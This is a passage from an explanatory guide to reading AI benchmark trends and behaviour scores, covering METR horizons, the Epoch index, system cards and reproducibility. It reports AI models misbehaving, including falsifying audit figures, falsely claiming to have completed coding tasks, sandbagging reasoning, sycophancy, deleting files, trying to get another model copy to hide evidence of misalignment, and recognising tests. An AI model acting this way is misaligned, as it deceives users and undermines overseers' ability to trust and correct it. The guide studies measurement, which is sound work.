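The end of a trend line gets the most attention but has the least data behind it. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. METR (2026) reviewed its method in March and found that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. METR is more likely to have overestimated the tasks with the longest estimates, so these errors probably inflate the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for them might lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

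The review used Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, as its main example. METR's standard method gave it a horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, the figure fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons barely changed. The difference came almost entirely from a few public tasks on optimising machine learning programs, including three that Opus 4.6 completed in every attempt. METR suspects that the model is good at optimisation and that a handful of tasks can change the result a lot. Training on the public tasks could also have explained the difference, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

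Improving a model's results can also lower its fitted time horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without occasional failures on very easy tasks, the fitted curve drops more steeply and crosses 50% success at a shorter task length.

A mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 worked in a similar way. Its fitting software had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, so progress looked a little faster than it was. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The doubling times in the January table predate it.

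A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, which models make up in a month at the fastest of the three rates. Errors of this size therefore matter more when comparing two new models than when asking whether horizons have grown over several years. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of its modelling choices, often a factor of two in either direction. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) had already said that many people overstate its precision.

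None of the tasks in the suite takes a person more than 30 hours. When a model passes nearly all of them, there are too few failures to pin down the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, so the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. In May it added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

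*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, it adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks broaden what METR measures, but a trend line that combines them with the earlier software tasks would have a break unless METR ran the older models on both.

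### Scales and curves

METR's chart has a logarithmic vertical axis, so every doubling takes up the same distance. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours because both are tenfold, but they may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. It found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI systems. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR's model assumes. The first tenfold rise is therefore much easier than the second.

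This may explain part of the steep growth since 2024. On METR's new suite, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o (May 2024) to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). It doubled about every 80 days, and most of that growth falls within the easy range. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the doubling time was about 110 days. Three models are too few to be conclusive, but this slowdown is what Fithian's result would predict if underlying progress had been steady.

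The success rate that the publisher chooses affects the height of the trend line more than its slope. METR also reports 80% horizons, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. When β, the steepness of the success curve, is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. If β is the same for every model, both horizons have the same doubling time. METR has found the two trends very similar.

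The last choice is which curve to fit to the points. METR fits an exponential, which is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. For models up to March 2025, it found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a particular date, or a straight line on an ordinary axis. It rejected an S-shaped curve, which grows quickly and then levels off, because it had seen no sign of growth slowing.

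The data can't rule out an S-curve, though, as METR's explanation implies. The early part of an S-curve looks almost like an exponential. If horizons were going to level off at 100 hours, a horizon of about 5 hours would be only 5% below the exponential. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from about half its estimate to more than twice it, which is too wide to detect a 5% shortfall. The good fit is evidence about the years the points cover, and forecasting beyond them also requires an argument that whatever caused the growth will continue.

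### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks can't support a long trend, because early models score close to zero on them and later ones close to 100%. Epoch AI's answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that each model has one capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, related by:

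score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the published scores.

The formula accounts for points being easier to gain in the middle of a benchmark than near either end. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On benchmarks with a slope of 1, that gain raises a score of 50% to 63%, but a score of 5% to only 8%. A reader who saw only the second increase might conclude that progress had stalled.

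The index also lets readers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. If models A and B both have scores on one benchmark, and B and C both have scores on another, the method can place A and C on the same scale. The comparison depends on the test set-ups being comparable, and often they weren't. Epoch ran some of the tests itself with a consistent set-up, but took other scores from outside sources, which generally used different set-ups for different models.

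Each benchmark average counts as one observation in the fit, whether it comes from 50 items or 10,000. A publisher who split a benchmark in two and reported both halves would roughly double those items' influence on the index without running a new test.

The scale has no natural unit or zero. Doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty would not change the predicted scores. Ho and colleagues therefore fix one benchmark, the common-sense reasoning test WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index then rescales the results to make them easier to interpret. An index score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores from the same fit.

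Adding a model or a benchmark means re-estimating everything, so old points can move even if nobody has retested the old models. Ho and colleagues think the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. They expect the estimated difficulty to fall as stronger models are tested. An older model's score on the same benchmark would then imply a lower capability than before. Taking the older model's point from last year's chart and the newer model's from this year's would therefore misstate the progress between them.

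Comparisons between versions of the index have the same problem. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI's internal version of the ECI shows frontier progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's shows 14 points a year since late 2024. The gap is poor evidence of an acceleration because the two figures cover different periods and come from different fits.

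A single number also hides specialisation. On SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its index value predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Two models with the same index value can therefore perform very differently on a particular kind of work. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capability isn't really one number, but defend the assumption as the simplest place to start.

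They also converted the scale into METR's time horizons to make it easier to interpret. The two measures agree fairly well (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). By their formula, 0.55 units a year corresponds to horizons growing by a factor of 7.6 a year, or doubling about every four months, although the main text of the paper gives around five months. The conversion relies on METR's early estimates, some of which METR has since changed by more than half, so a revision to one trend line can alter the other without readers noticing.

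### Trends inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish trends in their own work, using tasks and models that outsiders don't have. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

OpenAI's staff gave agents these tasks in the course of their work, so the mix can change from month to month. According to the same Russian report, OpenAI warns that employees may have assigned different tasks as the models improved. In the breakdown, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. If these were the only two kinds of task, and monitoring went from a fifth of the work to two fifths, the total success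 rate would rise from 36% to 47% with no improvement in either.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Forecasts based on the ECI and METR's horizons give values 33 and 41 times as long. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend suggests.

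Naam's point about the level is stronger than his point about growth. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's job. On growth, if we use METR's β of 0.6, the rise from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks equals about 1.7 doublings of the time horizon in seven months, or one every four months, which is close to the benchmark trend. Naam looked at a higher level of success over a shorter period. Since the mix of tasks may also have changed, we can't tell from either calculation how fast agents are improving at OpenAI's research.

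An outside evaluator with access to a company's data can help, but only as far as the company allows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt so far. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee, quotes METR's finding that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz gives METR's interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

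Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know the conclusion, the uncertainty and the kinds of evidence that are missing, but they can't refit the trend line with a different window or without a doubtful point.

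Readers also can't tell from the trend line what caused the acceleration. METR thinks most of it probably comes from AI doing research. *Iron Makes Iron* reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Either explanation would produce the same line, so telling them apart requires data on staff, computing power and how researchers used AI.

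## Judging an AI system's behaviour from summary scores

Companies and outside testers also publish scores for how often a model deceives people, flatters them, helps with harmful requests or acts without permission. Testers grade, average and plot the results as they would for an arithmetic test, but these scores are harder to interpret. People agree that the train journey in item 137 costs 63 euros, but they disagree about whether a model that leaves out an awkward fact has deceived anyone. Two deceptions can also differ far more in their consequences than two wrong sums.

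### Deciding what counts as misbehaviour

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage, measures how often they take "covert actions". OpenAI gives Apollo's definition in its GPT-5.5 system card, a document on the model's tests and safeguards published at release. A model acts covertly if it strategically misrepresents, omits or conceals information that users or developers would consider important. To apply this definition, a grader has to decide whether an omission was strategic and whether the missing fact mattered.

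Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* shows how much a summary score can depend on the definition of deception. After publishing its first results for GPT-5, Apollo adopted a stricter definition for one of its simulated situations, the Impossible Coding Task. GPT-5's deception rate on that task fell from 57% to 2.1%. Apollo's headline figure, an average over 24 situations, was 2.46% under the new definition. If all 24 count equally, the change lowered the average by about 2.3 percentage points, nearly halving it.

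Scores also depend on how the scenario is worded. In another of Apollo's tests, the model takes measurements for an organisation and reports them to an auditor, and honest figures could lead regulators to shut the organisation down. GPT-5 falsified the figures in 3.4% of runs when its instructions only gave it a goal, and in 21% when it was also told that nothing else mattered. In one run it invented a backup refrigerator to explain a refrigerator's temperature. Users give models both kinds of goal, in proportions nobody knows, so neither rate is the model's "true" rate of deception.

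OpenAI's older model o3 acted covertly about twice as often as GPT-5 overall, at 5.12%, but it almost never falsified the measurements, even with the stronger wording. The average also hides this reversal. A company that wants a model to file safety readings would learn more from that one test than from the average of all 24.

Testers also have to decide whether to count the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Kirgis and colleagues describe a case in which o3 considered underperforming on a test and then answered honestly. A grader that reads only the answer would find nothing wrong, and no harm was done, but someone who wants to know whether the model might underperform on another occasion would still want to count the reasoning.

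Rates of harmful compliance, meaning help with requests the model should refuse, have a similar problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card reports that, on a set of cybersecurity requests drawn from real conversations, GPT-5.4 followed OpenAI's policy 96.4% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 92.8% of the time, so the failure rate doubled. Because the set mixes harmful and legitimate requests, a reader can't tell from the percentages whether the extra failures were help for attackers, refusals to help honest security staff, or some of each. OpenAI also picked difficult cases and warns that the results don't represent ordinary use.

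### Equal rates and unequal harm

Suppose a company tests three office assistants on 1,000 runs each. Model A misbehaves in 2% of runs by falsely claiming to have proofread a letter. Model B also misbehaves in 2% of runs, but by deleting files the user wanted to keep. Model C deletes such files too, but in only 0.1% of runs. The company estimates that a letter that wasn't proofread costs it 1 euro on average and a lost set of files 2,000 euros.

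| | Rate of misbehaviour | Typical case | Cost per case | Expected cost per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | false claim to have proofread | €1 | €20 |
| Model B | 2% | deleted files | €2,000 | €40,000 |
| Model C | 0.1% | deleted files | €2,000 | €2,000 |

A and B have the same score, though B does 2,000 times as much damage. C has the best score of the three and still costs a hundred times as much as A. If a model misbehaves in several ways, the expected cost per run is the sum over all of them:

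expected cost = (rate₁ × cost₁) + (rate₂ × cost₂) + …

A publisher could report a sum of cases weighted by severity instead of a plain rate, but then readers would have to accept the publisher's weights, and some harms have no obvious weight. Separate counts for minor, serious and irreversible cases are more useful, because readers can apply their own weights.

Real agents' mistakes vary as much as these invented ones. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in all, and used language models to search some of the logs for particular behaviours. They point out that web benchmarks give the same score of zero to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's credit card details.

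On the airline benchmark that Kirgis and colleagues later audited, for example, GPT-5 failed to charge $50 for an extra bag. Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded $200 when its instructions set the amount at $100. Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. A table of passes and fails would show each of these as one failure.

Kapoor and colleagues found that the agent software in these runs had actual benchmark questions in its instructions, so they threw out its accuracy scores. The wrong charges still happened, but the leak is a reason not to treat them as typical. The researchers also checked mainly whether the flagged runs were real cases, because finding the cases the program had missed would have meant reading a huge number of long logs. Their work is therefore good evidence that agents make expensive mistakes of very different sizes, but weak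 evidence of how often they make them.

Kirgis and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, compared whole models. They found that GPT-4 Turbo gave in to pushy customers far more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar scores. This finding rests on the 13 valid airline tasks in which the simulated customer presses for something the policy forbids. A judge model counted a violation only if the policy clearly ruled out the request, the customer argued for an exception, and the agent then granted it.

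The paper concludes that some models with good scores would probably "degrade catastrophically" with hostile customers. Thirteen tasks are weak evidence for such a strong prediction, and the damage would depend on how many real customers pressure the model. If one in a hundred does, the airline may barely notice the difference between the two models, but it will notice if customers learn from each other that pressure works.

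### No failures in 300 runs

Severe misbehaviour may be so rare that a test doesn't catch a single case. Suppose a tester runs an agent 300 times and it never deletes anything it shouldn't. The observed rate is 0%, but a model with a small chance p of failing on each run can easily get through 300 runs without a failure. If the runs are independent, the probability of that is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

For p = 0.1%, it is 74%, so a tester would most likely see nothing wrong with a model that fails once in a thousand runs. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

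(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

The result is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate after n clean runs is 3/n. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million clean runs, which is not feasible for an agent that works for hours on each task.

If a model fails in none of 300 test runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1%. The true rate may be zero, but the limit can also be too low. If the grader notices only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 2%. If the 300 runs are 30 repeats of 10 scenarios, and the model either always or never fails on a given scenario, the tester has made only 10 observations, and the model could fail on up to 26% of similar scenarios. A reader who sees only "0%" needs to know at least how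 many runs and how many distinct scenarios there were.

A rare failure can still affect many people when a system is widely used. In April 2025 about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A failure that affected one in a million of them each week would have reached about 500 people, and a test of a few hundred or a few thousand runs would probably have missed it.

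Testers can find rare failures with less effort by looking for the situations most likely to produce them. Apollo's scenarios and experts' attempts to break a model's safeguards are both stress tests of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute spent six hours developing an attack on GPT-5.5 that got forbidden answers to every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, although a configuration problem kept the institute from confirming that the final version worked.

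An adversarial test shows that a failure is possible, but its success rate doesn't measure how often the failure happens in ordinary use. A low failure rate on ordinary requests is equally poor evidence of how often attackers will succeed, because they don't send a random sample of prompts and can keep using one that works.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI's account of a failed update shows what can happen when good totals conflict with a vague bad impression. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

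OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's standard evaluations, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, "generally looked good". In an A/B test, the company also gave a small group of users the new version and compared overall figures such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use, which suggested that those users liked it.

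Experts at OpenAI had also talked to the model, and some said that it felt slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although its researchers had been discussing the risk for some time. The company relied on the good scores despite the experts' unease.

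The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault. Among other changes, the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. The A/B test also relied on user ratings. If people like being flattered, a more flattering model gets better ratings in both training and the test, and testing on more users makes the result more precise without correcting that bias.

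By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. It also changed how it approves releases:

- It began adding tests for sycophancy to the approval process.
- It committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or personality, even if the only evidence is indirect or qualitative and the A/B results look good.
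- It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release.

OpenAI's main lesson was that it should have paid closer attention to its testers, which is probably right but easier to say in hindsight. The company doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine, so we can't tell how reliable their impressions are. Still, their unease gave OpenAI a reason to check whether the model agreed with people when it shouldn't, which the ratings alone would not have done. Unlike an outside reader, OpenAI could look at any response it wanted, so it could have checked by reading conversations from the A/B test.

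### When a model recognises a test

A behaviour score is useful only if the model behaves much the same when nobody is testing it. Evaluation awareness is when a model recognises, or seems to recognise, that it is being tested. The model may then change its behaviour. Testers usually look for signs of this awareness in the model's written reasoning.

For example, Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or fail on purpose, and OpenAI reported the results in its April 2026 system card. Apollo gave the model questions along with information suggesting that a high score could lead the developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on two versions of the test. On a third, where it had an incentive to score below 50%, it scored 99.6%. It was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that didn't sandbag on any of these tasks.

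The scores alone give no cause for concern. But in 52% of the samples from that third test, Apollo found at least moderate signs that the model thought it was in an alignment test, and in some the model explicitly called it a "sandbagging/deception eval". When Apollo asked the questions without the incentive to fail, the figure was 0%. The passage that created the incentive seems to have revealed that the model was being tested, which is hard to avoid because testers must present an incentive to find out whether a model resists it.

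This result has at least two possible explanations. GPT-5.5 may not sandbag, or it may have answered correctly because it recognised the trap, in which case it might behave differently where the trap is less obvious. The published figures give some support to the first explanation. Only 0.4% of the answers were wrong, so even if all of those came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, the model got more than 99% of that group right. It therefore did about equally well whether or not it mentioned a test. This isn't conclusive, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. OpenAI later said the result showed little evidence of deliberate underperformance, and cited the 52% of samples with clear signs of awareness as a reason to interpret it cautiously.

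Apollo Research's earlier work on GPT-5 shows the risk of assuming that awareness changes behaviour. In GPT-5's system card, Apollo reported that the model was less likely to act covertly in samples where it seemed aware of a test, which suggested that it behaved well because it thought it was being watched. Apollo then repeated the analysis with better graders. Awareness and deception still had a slight negative correlation across all 3,110 samples, but this came from differences between scenarios. Some scenarios produced a lot of awareness and little deception, and others the opposite. Within most individual scenarios the two were unrelated, and in one the model was more likely to act covertly when it showed awareness. Apollo withdrew its earlier interpretation, which it could do only because it had results for each sample. The overall rates of awareness and deception would have been consistent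 with either explanation.

### Alignment results in system cards

Most readers learn about a model's behaviour from its system card, so it matters who graded the model, which scenarios they used, and how much of the model's output the developer prints. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card combines several kinds of evidence.

Apollo ran the tests for deception, sabotage and sandbagging, using scenarios it had built to provoke them. OpenAI ran other tests on real conversations. To estimate how often GPT-5.5 would produce forbidden content, OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.4, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.5 generate a new final reply to each, and labelled the new replies automatically. These conversations are much closer to ordinary use than invented scenarios are, and they contain fewer signs of a test. But only the final reply comes from GPT-5.5, and OpenAI acknowledges that use changes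 over time and that it can't fully recreate the original circumstances.

OpenAI applied a similar method to its own staff's coding sessions. It found GPT-5.5 slightly more misaligned than its predecessor in most categories, with no evidence of serious misalignment in either model. Reporting frequency and severity separately is more informative than giving a single rate, but readers still have to rely on the company's judgment of what is serious.

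Apollo found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming job in 29% of samples on the Impossible Coding Task, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 showed no deception on the other covert action tasks. If Apollo had reported only an average of the 29% and nine tasks at zero, readers would have seen 2.9%. The card is more informative because it names the task and gives its rate.

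But this is also the task on which GPT-5's rate had dropped from 57% to 2.1% under a stricter definition, so readers will want to read some of the responses behind the 29%. The card's account of Apollo's tests contains none, and quotes only the model's phrase about a "sandbagging/deception eval". Apollo's own article on GPT-5 was more helpful, because readers can see from the invented refrigerator what Apollo counts as deception and decide whether they agree.

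Overall, Apollo reports in the card that it found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developers don't want. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a page that lists its assessments, gives this as the key finding and doesn't mention the 52% or the 29%. It lists much the same verdict for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and describes GPT-5.4 as comparable to GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.2.

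Verdicts like these are relative, and small changes can add up. If each of five successive models were 20% riskier than the one before, a tester might reasonably call each increase insubstantial, but the last model would be about two and a half times as risky as the starting point. Apollo reduces this problem by comparing a new model with several older ones. Some of its earlier verdicts were also absolute. For example, it judged GPT-5.2 unlikely to be capable of causing a catastrophe by scheming. Readers should check whether a card's verdict is relative or absolute.

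Outside testers have taken on more of this work. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI had the UK AI Security Institute test alignment, while Apollo again tested for sandbagging. But independent testing doesn't settle what the scores mean. Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and reported that Meta's Muse Spark showed more evaluation awareness than any model it had tested before. OpenAI's May 2026 guidance for outside evaluators leaves open how they should test claims about a model's tendencies.

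### Whether training teaches the test

Even a well-documented fall in misbehaviour may only mean that training has taught the models to game the benchmarks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, says that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether this has happened.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases, both in tests and in real use. Its developer trains it to behave well in situations that resemble the tests, and the measured rate drops to 0.5%. The published trend doesn't show whether behaviour in real use has improved too. The rate there may also have dropped to 0.5% if the model has learned to behave better in general, but it is still 5% if the model has learned only to recognise situations like the tests.

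Apollo Research notes that visible misbehaviour is becoming less common in leading models, and asks whether they are becoming aligned or just better at doing whatever they think their grader rewards. In a July 2026 paper, it found that the reinforcement learning companies use (training that rewards a model for preferred responses) increases reward-seeking. This makes Cotra's suspicion more plausible, although a general tendency to seek reward doesn't prove that any particular benchmark score is misleading.

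METR took a similar view in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. It said it might become more worried if future models showed far less undesirable behaviour, because they could have learned to evade detection. It had this concern because OpenAI had reported incidents that included attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misalignment, and METR had seen the model reason about the test environment.

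One objection is that any result counts against the developer, because a rise in misbehaviour is bad news and a fall may mean the model is hiding it. Scores from the same kind of test can't show whether a model has improved or is hiding its misbehaviour. Useful evidence would have to differ between those two cases, for example a comparison of misbehaviour in tests and in real work, or in familiar scenarios and new ones that the developer never trained on. METR thinks outsiders can't settle the question in an ordinary pre-release test, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

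Cotra thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, so auditing those claims is less urgent than producing and publishing much more concrete evidence. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could form their own opinions. People could also judge the evaluators, which is difficult when an evaluator reports only an overall verdict after visiting a company.

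She accepts that there will be limits, since companies need to protect trade secrets and evaluators are short of time. METR's own investigation of the attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, included a methods appendix but not the prompts METR used. More published evidence wouldn't remove her doubt about benchmarks unless it included behaviour outside them.

### Rates and chosen transcripts

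Reading transcripts instead of rates doesn't necessarily solve these problems, because a hand-picked transcript can mislead more than a rate. If a model does something alarming once in a thousand runs, a tester who runs it 5,000 times has a 99% chance of getting at least one alarming transcript. Another model might do the same thing in one run out of five, and the worst transcript from each could look identical. A developer can just as easily publish an exchange in which the model behaves very well.

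GPT-5's invented refrigerator is a striking piece of deception, and o3 hardly ever did anything like it in that scenario. Across all 24 of Apollo's scenarios, however, GPT-5 acted covertly about half as often as o3. Anyone who compared the two models using only such transcripts would conclude that GPT-5 was the more deceptive. To compare models, readers need the number of cases, the number of runs and the definition of a case. Transcripts can then help them check the definition, ideally with some that the publisher didn't choose.

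The exception is misbehaviour so serious that its frequency hardly matters. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the burden of proof depends on the question. If an evaluator wants to know whether a coding agent ever deletes databases, a few confirmed incidents may be enough, and the search should aim above all to avoid missing any. A firm deciding whether to let an agent near its only copy of a customer database can act on a single confirmed deletion. If it is choosing between two agents that have both deleted databases, it needs to know how often each did so, and in how many runs.

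## Reproducing a score and finding errors in it

Re-running a published test requires the model and a full description of the test, but most publishers omit part of the description. Even a faithful re-run will repeat any mistakes in the items or the grader, which people have usually found by reading items and responses.

### What a re-run needs

To repeat the 72% on the invented benchmark of 500 questions, an outsider would have to match all of the following.

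| Part of the test | What the publisher should record | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model | exact version, company hosting it, date of the run | the host has put a newer model behind the same name |
| Items | benchmark version, which items and how many | two testers use different subsets |
| Prompt | full text of the instructions | the model leaves out the "Answer:" line |
| Sampling settings | temperature, maximum length of a response, number of attempts | the response stops before the answer |
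| Harness | name and version, tools, rule for stopping | the agent lacks a tool or gives up sooner |
| Computing environment | exact software, time and memory limits | a missing package ends the run |
| Grader | version of the code, or the judge model and its instructions | a stricter rule rejects the same answers |

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe a case where this information was missing. They found two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for what seemed to be the same model. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still couldn't tell which to cite. The testers had used different agent software, and the version label on the official software had since moved to a different release.

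They then checked twelve well-known benchmark papers for five kinds of information: the exact benchmark, the harness, the model's settings, the cost, and the reasons for failures. Each paper got 0, 0.5 or 1 for each kind. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older benchmarks, such as MMLU, averaged 0.66. None of the eight fully identified the software environment. Several gave the name of a stored copy, but its owner can put different software under that name. A digest, which is a code calculated from the contents, would show exactly which version was used.

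A general model name such as "gpt-4o" can also mislead, because companies silently redirect it to newer versions. Two papers that tested "gpt-4o" six months apart may have tested different models. One person scored all twelve papers, once each, and some of the decisions were close. For instance, the original SWE-bench paper got 0 for its harness because it tested models without agent software. Another auditor might have marked the question as not applicable.

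A score can also depend on how the test environment limits memory. Anthropic explains that the software isolating each task guarantees it a certain amount of memory and shuts it down if it reaches a hard limit. If a tester sets the guarantee and the limit to the same figure, a momentary spike can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded. Terminal-Bench's leaderboard allows such spikes, so anyone who copies its memory figures but enforces them strictly is running a harder test.

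Sometimes a benchmark's published description and its published code don't match. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, records separately what each benchmark's paper describes and what its code does. Where these conflict or leave a gap, the auditors chose a setting themselves, and they acknowledge that other readings may also be correct. Two people could therefore follow the same benchmark faithfully and get different scores.

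### Why a faithful re-run can still differ

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 complete runs of LiveMCPBench, a test of 95 tasks in which agents call outside tools. All runs used the same configuration, but the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Both the agent and the judge model, which writes a new list of key points for each task before grading it, behaved differently from run to run.

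If two people each run this test once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of:

√2 × 5.4 = 7.6 points

A second score 10 points from the first is therefore no sign of a mistake. Only a gap of about 15 points or more would be surprising. Independent luck on each of the 95 tasks would give a single run's score a standard deviation of at most 4.7 points. The 23 runs varied more than that, so some may have been easier or harder throughout, although 23 runs are too few to be sure.

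The model may also have changed since the original test. *CARE-MH* (2026) repeated two benchmarks on mental health conversations, and most of its figures were within 0.05 of the originals. Its researchers think the larger differences arose because the models now available under the same names behave differently.

Outsiders can't re-run a retired model unless the company has published its weights (the numbers that define it). If it has, anyone with a copy and enough computing power can still test the model years later.

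A benchmark can lose its judge in the same way. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for tests that use judge models, lists the judge that each benchmark originally used. AlpacaEval, for example, compares a system's answers to 805 instructions with stored answers from one version of GPT-4, and the same version picks the winners. After that model is retired, the stored answers will still be available, but the model can't grade new systems. A replacement judge's scores aren't directly comparable with those on the old leaderboard. But if the testers kept every system's responses, the new judge can grade those too, which puts old and new systems on the same scale.

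### The Evaluation Cards audit

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often published results include the information needed to re-run the evaluation. They built a database on top of Every Eval Ever, the shared format for evaluation results. By June 2026 the database held about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Their software recognises different names for the same model or benchmark, then checks which fields of each record are filled in.

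The record of an ordinary test must give at least the temperature and the maximum response length. For a test of agents, it must also give the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one required field. The maximum response length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%.

This test is lenient in that a record can pass without the prompt, the hardware or the random seed (a number that fixes the random choices), so someone might still be unable to re-run the 3.5% that pass. It is also too strict in some ways. Some reasoning models don't let users set a temperature, so there may be nothing to report. The audit also checks its own database rather than the original documents, so settings that a company gives in an appendix count as missing if nobody copies them into the record.

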